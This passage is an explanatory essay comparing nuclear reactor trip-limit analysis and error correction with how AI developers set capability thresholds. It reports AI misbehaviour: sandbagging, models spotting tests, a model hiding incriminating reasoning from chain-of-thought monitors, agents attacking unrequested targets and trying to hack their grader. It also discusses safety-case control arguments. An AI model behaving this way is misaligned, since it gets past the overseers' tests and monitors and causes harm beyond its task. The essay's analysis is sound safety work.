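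The company still had to show that the formula worked at that pressure. The approved ranges for the two types of fuel in the core did not extend to 585 psig, so GE Hitachi checked whether the formulas for those fuels could predict the results of low-pressure tests on a newer type. The NRC accepted this evidence. *Hope Creek Generating Station − Issuance of Amendment No. 229* (Kim, 2021) notified the company of the approval on August 17, 2021, more than 16 years after General Electric's report.

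The change at Hope Creek seems reasonable, even though it looks suspicious to lower a safety limit until an upset no longer violates it. Experiments support the change, and the alternative had a safety drawback of its own. But part of the evidence is indirect, since it comes from tests on a different fuel.

### An amplifier that ran out of range

In the third case, the analysis was sound, but the equipment did not work as the analysis required. The overtemperature trip has to lower its setpoint as the coolant gets hotter. At Duke Power's McGuire and Catawba plants, the setpoint stopped falling when the coolant became unusually hot.

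The amplifier that processed the average temperature had to cover 530 to 630 °F with an output of no more than 10 volts. Westinghouse originally set its gain, the factor by which it multiplies a signal, below 1, so the output stayed within range. In 1983 Duke prepared McGuire for a new type of fuel and raised K₂, the constant that determines how far the setpoint falls for each degree. Its engineers adjusted the amplifier to match, which pushed the gain above 1. The output then reached 10 volts before the temperature reached 630 °F.

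The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991) gives the constants and temperatures in this table. The gains in the last row are estimates that assume the input rises evenly from 0 to 10 volts between 530 and 630 °F.

| | McGuire | Catawba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original K₂ | 0.0133 per °F | 0.0133 per °F |
| Later K₂ | 0.0222 per °F | 0.02401 per °F |
| Temperature at which the setpoint stopped falling | About 597 °F | About 592 °F |
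| Estimated gain | 1.49 | 1.61 |

At McGuire, 597 °F is only about 9 °F above the normal average temperature at full power. If the coolant had slowly reached 610 °F, the setpoint should have fallen by another 29 percentage points (13 °F × 2.22 points per °F), but it would not have moved. Duke had raised K₂ to make the setpoint fall more steeply, but above 597 °F the change had the opposite effect.

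Engineers found the mistake in 1991 while they were rescaling the McGuire trip for another load of fuel. Duke told the NRC on July 17. By July 19 it had replaced resistors at both plants to spread the gain across the circuit, so that no amplifier ran out of range. Two weeks after Duke's report, Commonwealth Edison reported similar conditions at its Braidwood and Byron plants.

Westinghouse then calculated how far the error could have reduced the DNBR. The NRC's *Information Notice 91-52, Supplement 1* (1992) reports that the ratio could have fallen below the design value of 1.3, but not below 1.0. If the DNB formula is right on average, a rod at 1.0 still has roughly an even chance of reaching DNB, so the error could have used up the whole allowance for scatter in the formula. The NRC also warned that the calculation might not cover the worst conditions at every affected plant.

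Westinghouse found that two other types of protection equipment could have the same problem. It recommended scaling the circuits so that the setpoint would reach its lowest design value before the amplifier reached its maximum output, even in the worst transient.

### A forgotten filter at Robinson

At the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, one of the older plants with bypass pipes, the temperature sensors originally sat directly in the water. In 1988 the plant's owner, Carolina Power & Light, removed the pipes and installed sensors in metal sleeves, called thermowells. Heat takes time to pass through a sleeve, so the overtemperature trip needed a new analysis.

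Gottula (1988), in *H. B. Robinson Unit 2 Chapter 15 Overtemperature ΔT Trip Event Analysis*, recalculated the three events in which the plant depended on the overtemperature ΔT trip to keep the DNBR above its limit of 1.17. He assumed a 4-second lag for the sleeve and sensor, and a further 0.75-second delay for the electronics, the breakers and the release of the rods. K₁, the trip's setpoint under normal conditions, was 1.24 with instrument errors included.

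| Event | Lowest DNBR |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of electrical load | 1.19 |
| Control rods withdraw at power | 1.19 |
| One control rod drops into the core | 1.23 |

After a loss of load, the rods began to fall at 15.5 seconds, when power had reached about 117.5 percent. The DNBR was lowest 0.8 seconds later. All three events met the limit, two of them by less than 2 percent.

But the analysis had left out the capacitors that filtered electrical noise in the modules that calculated ΔT and the average temperature, and these capacitors slowed the signal. Baucom and Chambers (1991), in *Licensee Event Report 91-009*, give measured lags of 1.05 to 1.8 seconds for the six modules. Each lag was longer than the 0.75 seconds Gottula had allowed for all the electronics, the breakers and the rod release together.

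A review of the trip's delays uncovered the problem in August 1991, after the plant had run with it for about three years. At noon on August 16, Carolina Power & Light declared all three channels of the trip inoperable. It told the NRC 35 minutes later and began shutting down the reactor that afternoon. Workers removed the capacitors, and the plant was back on the grid two days later.

The fuel supplier then checked whether the trip would have protected the core. It preliminarily found enough margin for an extra 2-second delay. For this check, it replaced the assumed coolant flow with the actual flow in the two fuel cycles concerned, and used either the actual temperature feedback or the value in the technical specifications. Pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the analysis had made up for the missing delay.

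Baucom and Chambers trace the oversight to the company that designed the modification, which apparently never made clear that the capacitors had to be removed. Carolina Power & Light's own reviewers missed them too. Reports in 1988 and 1989 had already described other errors that affected the same trip's setpoint.

### How the rules bring errors to light

Part 21 of the NRC's regulations covers defects in safety equipment and services. A supplier or plant owner that finds a possible defect must evaluate it, normally within 60 days. Once its responsible officer learns that the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, the company must notify the NRC within two days and in writing within 30 days. A supplier that cannot judge the effect on a particular plant must inform its customers within five working days so they can judge it themselves.

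These duties can extend to calculations. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-52* (1985) discusses them in connection with errors in a supplier's program for estimating radiation doses. The NRC's *Headquarters Daily Report* (2004) describes a Part 21 report about the process that General Electric and its fuel company used to set the critical power limit. The companies had found that the process could produce a limit that was not conservative enough, and they notified the affected plants.

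Section 50.59 deals with changes that a plant owner makes. The owner may modify the plant without asking the NRC first, unless the change affects the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. For example, the owner needs approval if the change would:

- make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- exceed or alter a design limit for the fuel cladding, the coolant circuit or the containment
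- replace an analysis method in the safety report with one that the NRC has not approved for that use.

The owner must record its reasoning and periodically send the NRC a summary of such changes. The current criteria date from 1999, so engineers at Robinson worked under an earlier version.

Analysts do another check at each refuelling, usually every 18 to 24 months. They compare the new core with the values assumed in the accident analyses, such as the strength of the temperature feedback, the power of the hottest rod and the reactivity that the control rods can remove. If a value is outside its assumed range, they have to recalculate the events it affects or redesign the core.

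How quickly a plant corrects an error depends partly on which rule the error breaks. Robinson's technical specifications required a minimum number of working channels, so the plant had to shut down within hours. At the plants affected by SC05-03, the protection equipment still worked as designed, and the violation would occur only in a rare upset. Those plants kept running while the industry and the NRC discussed a solution.

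### What the checks can miss

Part 21 applies only once somebody suspects a defect. General Electric found and reported the problem with its pressure calculation only because it had developed a better model.

A review under Section 50.59 depends on how well engineers understand what a change affects. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-68* describes a 1988 inspection at the Zion plant in Illinois. Some setpoint calculations for modified instruments allowed for 12 months of drift, although technicians checked the instruments only every 18 months. If drift grows steadily with time, that allowance covers only two-thirds of it. Other calculations ignored the effect of moving the point where an instrument connects to the plant, and both errors made the margin look larger than it was.

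The refuelling check can also introduce mistakes. Duke's engineers created the fault at McGuire while preparing for new fuel, and found it about eight years later while doing the same job again. The check also covers only quantities that analysts already know to be important. Before 1972 these did not include gaps between pellets, so the check could not have revealed densification.

Ordinary operation does little to reveal an error in a trip limit, because a plant may run for years without an upset that needs that trip. Routine tests can also miss the error if technicians check the equipment against instructions that contain the same mistake.

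Plant owners do not always have to act on a warning about a problem found at another plant. *Information Notice No. 91-52*, for example, asked other owners to consider whether they had the same problem, but required no action or reply.

If an error gets past all these checks, only spare margin elsewhere in the analysis can protect the fuel, as it apparently would have at Robinson.

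## How are AI trigger levels derived from threat models?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems also set trigger levels, called capability thresholds, for what a system can do. The companies commit to add safeguards, restrict access or stop development when a new model reaches a threshold. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) each publish a policy with such thresholds. To set them, the companies start from threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm with an AI system, through what steps, and how much the system would contribute.

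### From a path to harm to a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of the method, which has four steps:

1. Describe a path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. Find the point on that path where help from an AI system would matter.
3. State the ability that would supply this help. This statement is the threshold.
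4. Choose or build tests that indicate whether a model has the ability.

In biology, for example, one path to harm starts with a person who has basic technical training and wants to make a known biological weapon. Such people mostly lack expertise, so a model reaches the threshold if it gives them "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The tests then cover the model's expert knowledge and its ability to help with laboratory problems.

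OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to harm, and the ability behind it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and not achievable on that scale or at that cost without advanced AI. OpenAI places dangers that don't yet meet all five criteria in a separate group for research. One of these is "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a safety test than in real use. A danger can therefore lack a threshold because nobody knows how to test for it.

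Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

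An internal committee reviews and approves the threat models. The framework contains no calculation linking thousands of deaths to a particular level of ability, so that link depends on the judgement of OpenAI's staff and the experts they consult.

### Capability, risk and outcome

A threshold can also apply to risk itself. A company might decide that a model must not add more than 0.01 successful attacks of a certain kind per year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is more principled because it directly limits the amount of danger. But a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, which also depends on who uses it and what they attempt.

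Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first define a risk threshold, use it to help set a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold for its decisions.

Suppose that 20 groups attempt the attack each year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. To stay within a limit of 0.01 extra successful attacks per year, a model may raise each group's chance by at most 0.01 ÷ 20, or 5 in 10,000. The capability threshold is then the level of help that makes a group six times as likely to succeed. Evaluators still have to find out which test score corresponds to that much help, which is usually the hardest part.

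This order helps because someone has to write down the number of groups, their chance of success and the acceptable risk, so others can dispute each figure. A company that starts with the capability doesn't reveal how much risk it considers acceptable. The case against relying on risk estimates alone is that small changes in uncertain inputs can produce almost any answer, and the company making the estimate also wants to release the model.

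Some thresholds instead concern outcomes, whether observed or expected. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model adds expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's is based on what the model can do. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for example if few attackers could get access to it.

### How the three policies differ

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the three companies' wording and tried to derive common minimum thresholds from it. The table summarises that wording.

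| Area | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (February to April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this without human help against many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | No threshold |
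| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: lets experts develop a dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Upper: significantly helps expert teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19 |
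| AI research | High: equals a capable research assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automates research | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

These differences had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks, introduced safeguards and started a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in the same cyber test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of the policy had described the danger and left the threshold for later. Anthropic then dropped the cyber category in February 2026.

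All three companies describe roughly the same lower level for biology, but Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic found its own lower threshold too vague to judge with confidence. Anthropic also wrote that its upper threshold, read literally, already applied to many models. It considered that reading far from the danger it had in mind and expected to revise the text.

OpenAI's April 2025 version still appears to be in force in December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a separate governance document that this version remained the foundation of its approach, and in August the company announced a revision. Anthropic issued three versions of its policy between February and April 2026, so its current wording may be newer than the wording in the table. Google DeepMind's may be too.

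### When the trigger is a rate of progress

Automated AI research could speed up the development of better AI systems, which would speed it up further. This threat has no particular attacker or victim. OpenAI's stated reason is that new abilities and risks might then emerge faster than its oversight could identify and reduce them, and that people might lose control of the system itself. Anthropic is similarly concerned that if automation doubled the pace of progress, even greater acceleration could follow. Google DeepMind's response to reaching its threshold is a higher level of security.

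OpenAI's Critical level has two tests, and meeting either one is enough. The early test is whether an AI agent does research better than any human scientist. The late test is whether a model produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up "for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would then take about four weeks.

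Anthropic's threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computers. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, models improve by a factor of 9 on the two combined, or by 81 (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

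A fivefold speed-up sounds much later than a twofold one, but the duration matters too. The extra progress, in years of normal progress, is:

extra progress = (speed − 1) × duration in years

| Speed and duration | Total progress | Extra progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice normal for 12 months | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| Five times normal for 3 months | 1.25 years | 1.0 year |
| Five times normal for 7 months | 2.9 years | 2.3 years |

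Anterola and colleagues show that the two thresholds allow the same extra progress if "several months" means three. They use this result to justify a common minimum of AI progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

An online forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI's late sign allows about three years of progress before it applies. The table shows this is about right if "several months" means seven. OpenAI doesn't define that phrase or what counts as a generation, so the post's objection that the threshold is unmeasurable is better supported. The post also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked area in which no outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5.

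As a remedy, the post proposes a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. An independent body would judge whether models had reached that level. The proposal would use measurements from METR, a research organisation that times such tasks. This would require new tests, because by May 2026 the best models failed few of the tasks in METR's existing set.

### Measuring the speed-up

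To make their floor measurable, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many AI tests. They divide the rise in a company's best score by the time between two models:

rate = (new score − old score) ÷ time between releases

A model crosses the floor if this rate is at least five times the company's earlier trend and the two models are at least three months apart. The trend has to come from a fixed period. If the period kept moving, a steady acceleration would raise the trend too, and the ratio might never reach five.

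They tried this on Mythos Preview, using scores that Anthropic calculated from its own selection of tests. Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, which is a rate of 43.6 points per year. That was 2.7 times the trend of 16.4 points per year from two older Claude models. To reach a factor of five, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

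Progress at 2.7 times the trend is below the common fivefold floor but above the twofold rate in Anthropic's own threshold. Mythos Preview did not necessarily cross Anthropic's threshold, which also depends on the cause of the acceleration, and the comparison covers less than five months. But if the pace had continued for a little over seven months, Anthropic would have gained a full extra year of progress without reaching the floor. The two thresholds allow equal progress only at the speeds and durations in the table, so a long, moderate acceleration can go unnoticed under the fivefold floor.

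The index also can't show why progress has accelerated. A company might just have bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, since other risks would grow faster too. They also acknowledge that the measurement lags. A new model's score reflects research done before that model existed, so by the time a company crosses the floor, it already has a stronger model to speed up the next round of research.

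### Calculating expected harm

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm. For each kind of attack, they use:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. AI's estimated effect is the difference between the harm calculated with AI and the harm calculated without it.

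Their figures for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, show how it works. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50 percent chance of success and $4 million in harm per success. This gives $100 billion a year. A model like Mythos Preview is assumed to add 10 percent more attempts, of which 60 percent succeed:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

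Ten such calculations add up to $500 billion of harm without AI and $67.9 billion of additional harm if anyone can use the model through a public online service. Other ways of releasing the same model change the result:

| Who can use the model | Additional harm per year |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
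| Approved users only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

The comparison figure is $1 billion, from California's law on advanced AI. To keep damage below that figure, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5 percent of the exposure that a public service creates. The comparison is loose because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

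The authors say that almost all of these inputs are their own estimates. Only the $500 billion total comes from outside research, and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors chose the ten sets of figures to add up to that total. They cite no source for the effects of the different forms of release. The model also leaves out any benefit that AI brings to defenders.

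The 60 percent success rate is also doubtful. It comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of such an attack:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

This is about a seventh of the figure they used, and it would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They report the discrepancy but don't resolve it. The multiplication still illustrates the second step of threat modelling, because it shows how help at one stage changes the overall chance. The fourth factor is the chance of moving from one computer to others on the network. If AI raised it from 0.65 to 0.80, the overall chance would rise from 8.4 to 10.3 percent.

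### A floor at the first complete attack

The proposed cyber floor uses the same test that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to track progress across models, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model crosses the lowest floor once it completes the whole attack within 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
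| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues emphasise that the floor is not based on the harm calculation. Their model gives $49.9 billion of additional harm for a system that never completes the attack, and $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5. Most of the harm comes from simple crimes such as phishing, which the test doesn't measure. Both figures are far above $1 billion, so the calculation could not justify putting the floor at the first complete attack.

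They argue that this point marks a change in kind, and that a boundary between zero and one is harder to dispute than one at, say, 5 percent. They add that OpenAI and the AI Security Institute independently saw a meaningful threshold at about the same point. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, although the model completed none of its ten runs, so the floor comes later than OpenAI's own trigger.

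To decide whether a model has crossed the floor, evaluators use its number of successes to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range of true success rates compatible with the result. The model crosses the floor if the lower end is above zero. Anterola and colleagues intend this rule to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the outcome.

The rule doesn't do that. After one success in *n* runs, the lower end of the usual 95 percent interval is:

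1 − 0.975^(1/n)

For 10 runs this is 0.25 percent, and for 100 runs 0.025 percent. It is above zero for any number of runs, so the rule is equivalent to "at least one success". That may be a sensible rule, since a model that can't complete the attack will never do so, but the interval adds nothing to it. The interval also doesn't protect against a false success, for instance if a model had seen the solution in its training data.

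The more likely mistake is to miss a model that has the ability:

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 runs | Chance of no success in 59 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 55 percent |
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 5 percent |
| 20 percent | 11 percent | About 2 in a million |

A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts would probably have no successes in a ten-run test, and so would pass it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model's success rate is below 5 percent, evaluators need 59 failures in a row, and the same calculation gives the 59 runs used in reactor analysis. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as below 5 percent, but ten failures in ten runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about 26 percent.

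Avoiding a decision based on one run requires the lower end of the interval to exceed some rate above zero. With a 5 percent limit, a model would need three successes in ten runs, so Mythos Preview would cross it and GPT-5.5 would not. Someone would then have to justify the 5 percent, which the paper's approach was meant to avoid.

The number of runs and the token limit also need to be fixed in advance, as they recommend. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of runs has a 10 percent chance of crossing the trigger level in 10 runs and a 63 percent chance in 100. Performance also kept improving as models used more tokens, with no sign of levelling off at 100 million.

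### What is missing in biology

Anterola and colleagues could not set a floor for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no records for estimating how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, but nobody can check those estimates against real attacks.

The available tests cover only parts of the path. Models score so highly on tests of planning that these tests no longer distinguish between them. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52 percent and experts about 22 percent. No test covers delivery, the stage at which an attacker would release the agent.

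Anthropic has come closest to testing the whole path, in trials that measure how much a model helps people write laboratory plans. Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97. The second figure is just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, was judged slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then perform below their ability.

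Anterola and colleagues describe what a floor might look like. A panel of experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine the estimates many times to allow for their uncertainty. The model would cross the floor if, for example, it doubled the overall chance of success at the 90th percentile of these simulations. The help would have to come at the stages that now stop most attackers, which depend on materials and practical skill.

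They justify this last condition by arguing that more help with planning would leave the overall chance unchanged, but their own formula doesn't support that. Suppose an attack has two stages, planning with a 40 percent chance of success and a second stage with a 1 percent chance, so the overall chance is 0.4 percent. If AI doubles the chance for planning to 80 percent, the overall chance doubles to 0.8 percent, just as it would if AI doubled the chance for the second stage. The argument holds only if planning already succeeds nearly every time, or if what matters is the absolute increase, which is small here. If the floor is a ratio, they need a separate reason to ignore help with planning.

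### How OpenAI applied its Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest kind of threshold to a model it was developing called Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
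| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Declared that Astra met the Critical level |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), followed a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor it whenever it acted as an agent. OpenAI took these steps 25 days before it had proof that Astra was at the Critical level.

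The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cites both the evidence about Astra and an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. The pause affected reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

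OpenAI gave its evidence for the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

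This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't exactly match the threshold's wording. The first of OpenAI's two alternative definitions requires working attacks "of all severity levels" on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes results for a browser and an operating system, and doesn't specify how many systems count as many. No score defines the threshold, and OpenAI concluded from all the evidence together that Astra had crossed it.

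Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. It stopped some work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted the large run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but did not publish its account of the safeguards Critical models need until September 1, four days later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so it was revising the rules while applying them.

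One safeguard was also less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol did, and judged the safeguards as a whole sufficient for release.

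### Proposals for shared thresholds

OpenAI has since held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The reviews assess whether the safeguards are adequate for the model's abilities and the access it will have, so the decision depends on more than a capability threshold.

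OpenAI's leaders then proposed thresholds for the whole industry. At each one, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going further. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the leaders would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

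Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on a particular attack or test. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

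A perplexity threshold would not come from a threat model, since a model that is good at cyberattacks could have the same perplexity as one that isn't. OpenAI suggests focusing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Developers would then have to stop when a safeguard no longer worked well enough, even if nobody had identified a particular path to harm.

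## Which steps of the reactor method carry over to AI?

The table compares the steps behind a reactor trip limit with what AI developers do when they set and apply capability thresholds.

| Step | Reactor analysis | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed criterion | The regulator adopts limits on pressure, fuel damage and dose | Partial: companies and laws describe severe harm, but not how likely it may be |
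| Event list | Analysts sort upsets by frequency and physical effect | Partial: threat models cover a few chosen dangers |
| Starting assumptions | Analysts use the worst end of each known range | Partial: evaluators can test with strong tools and large budgets, but don't know the upper end |
| Assumed failures | One rod sticks and one component fails | Partial: some safety arguments assume that a safeguard fails, but no common rule requires it |
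| Model linking trigger to harm | Engineers check programs and formulas against experiments | None that anyone has validated |
| Delay | Technicians measure it and analysts include it | Little: companies sometimes act early, but their thresholds contain no calculated allowance |
| Correction of errors | Owners and suppliers have legal duties to report and recheck | Partial: outside reviews are mostly voluntary |

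### How much risk is acceptable?

Every US pressurised water reactor has to meet the same kind of acceptance criteria, such as keeping peak pressure below 110 percent of design pressure. AI developers have no equivalent. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws in California and New York require developers to reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition doesn't include an acceptable probability, so a developer can't tell from it whether a 1 in 1,000 chance per year would be too high.

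AI companies' own policies do a poor job of defining risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company will accept, expressed as probability and severity. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds in the policies depend on words such as "severe" with no way to measure them.

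Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about one death per year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks people normally accept in daily life. He thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

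The criteria in Chapter 15 are mostly engineering limits, and analysts don't calculate them from a figure like Starr's. AI regulation could likewise use a practical criterion before anyone agrees on an acceptable number of deaths, but someone other than the developer would have to adopt it.

### Attackers who change their plans

A reactor's event list can be useful even if it is incomplete, because a fault can disturb the core in only a few physical ways. No similar limit applies to an AI threat model, and attackers, unlike equipment faults, can adapt to precautions. If a company blocks one route to a cyberattack, the attacker can look for another. Past frequencies are also less reliable for predicting attacks, because attackers may make more attempts once a new model makes success more likely.

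Developers could still copy reactor designers' systematic search for risks. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies concentrate on risk categories they have already chosen, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why a wider search matters. Cyber thresholds mainly cover what a model could do for an attacker, but here the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened at its own company. Nuclear regulators have used operating experience in the same way to add events to the list.

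### Testing for the worst case

Reactor analysts start from pessimistic assumptions, and AI evaluators can do the same by giving a model good software tools, many attempts and a lot of computing power, and by undoing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. If the model still fails at a dangerous task, an ordinary user probably can't make it succeed either.

Assuming the worst case is one of the easier steps to copy, but the worst case is harder to find for an AI model. The AP1000's starting pressure stays within 50 psi of normal because its controls keep it there and engineers know the instrument errors. Nobody knows the corresponding upper end of an AI model's performance. In the simulated network attack, for example, models were still improving at the token limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better than the evaluators.

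Stelling and colleagues also point out that better tools can make a model more dangerous after its release. Evaluators therefore need to leave a margin for later improvements and repeat their tests, much as reactor analysts recheck their assumptions at each refuelling.

### Assuming that a safeguard fails

Under a single-failure rule, a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate even if any one of them doesn't work. Suppose it has a filter on requests, a check on users' identities and a monitor that watches what the model does, and each stops 90 percent of harmful attempts. If the three miss attempts independently of one another, 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all of them. If one safeguard isn't working, 1 in 100 gets through, and the company would have to show that this rate is acceptable.

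Some published safety cases come close to this rule. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Stelling and colleagues describe one type, the control argument, that safeguards prevent harm even if the model has dangerous abilities. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched such a case for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside a company. They assume that the agent may try to steal data, so its training has already failed as a safeguard, and they have testers build models that try to get past the other controls. The sketch covers only the failure of training, while the reactor rule applies to each component in turn.

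The greater danger, as with the breakers at Salem, is a cause that defeats several safeguards at once. In the example above, suppose 1 attempt in 50 uses a trick that gets past both the filter and the monitor. About 3 attempts in 1,000 would then succeed, three times as many as before.

Real systems show signs of this problem. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that, about half the time, Astra detected that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading that reasoning. If a model behaves differently in response to cues that people are watching, both safety tests and monitoring become less reliable.

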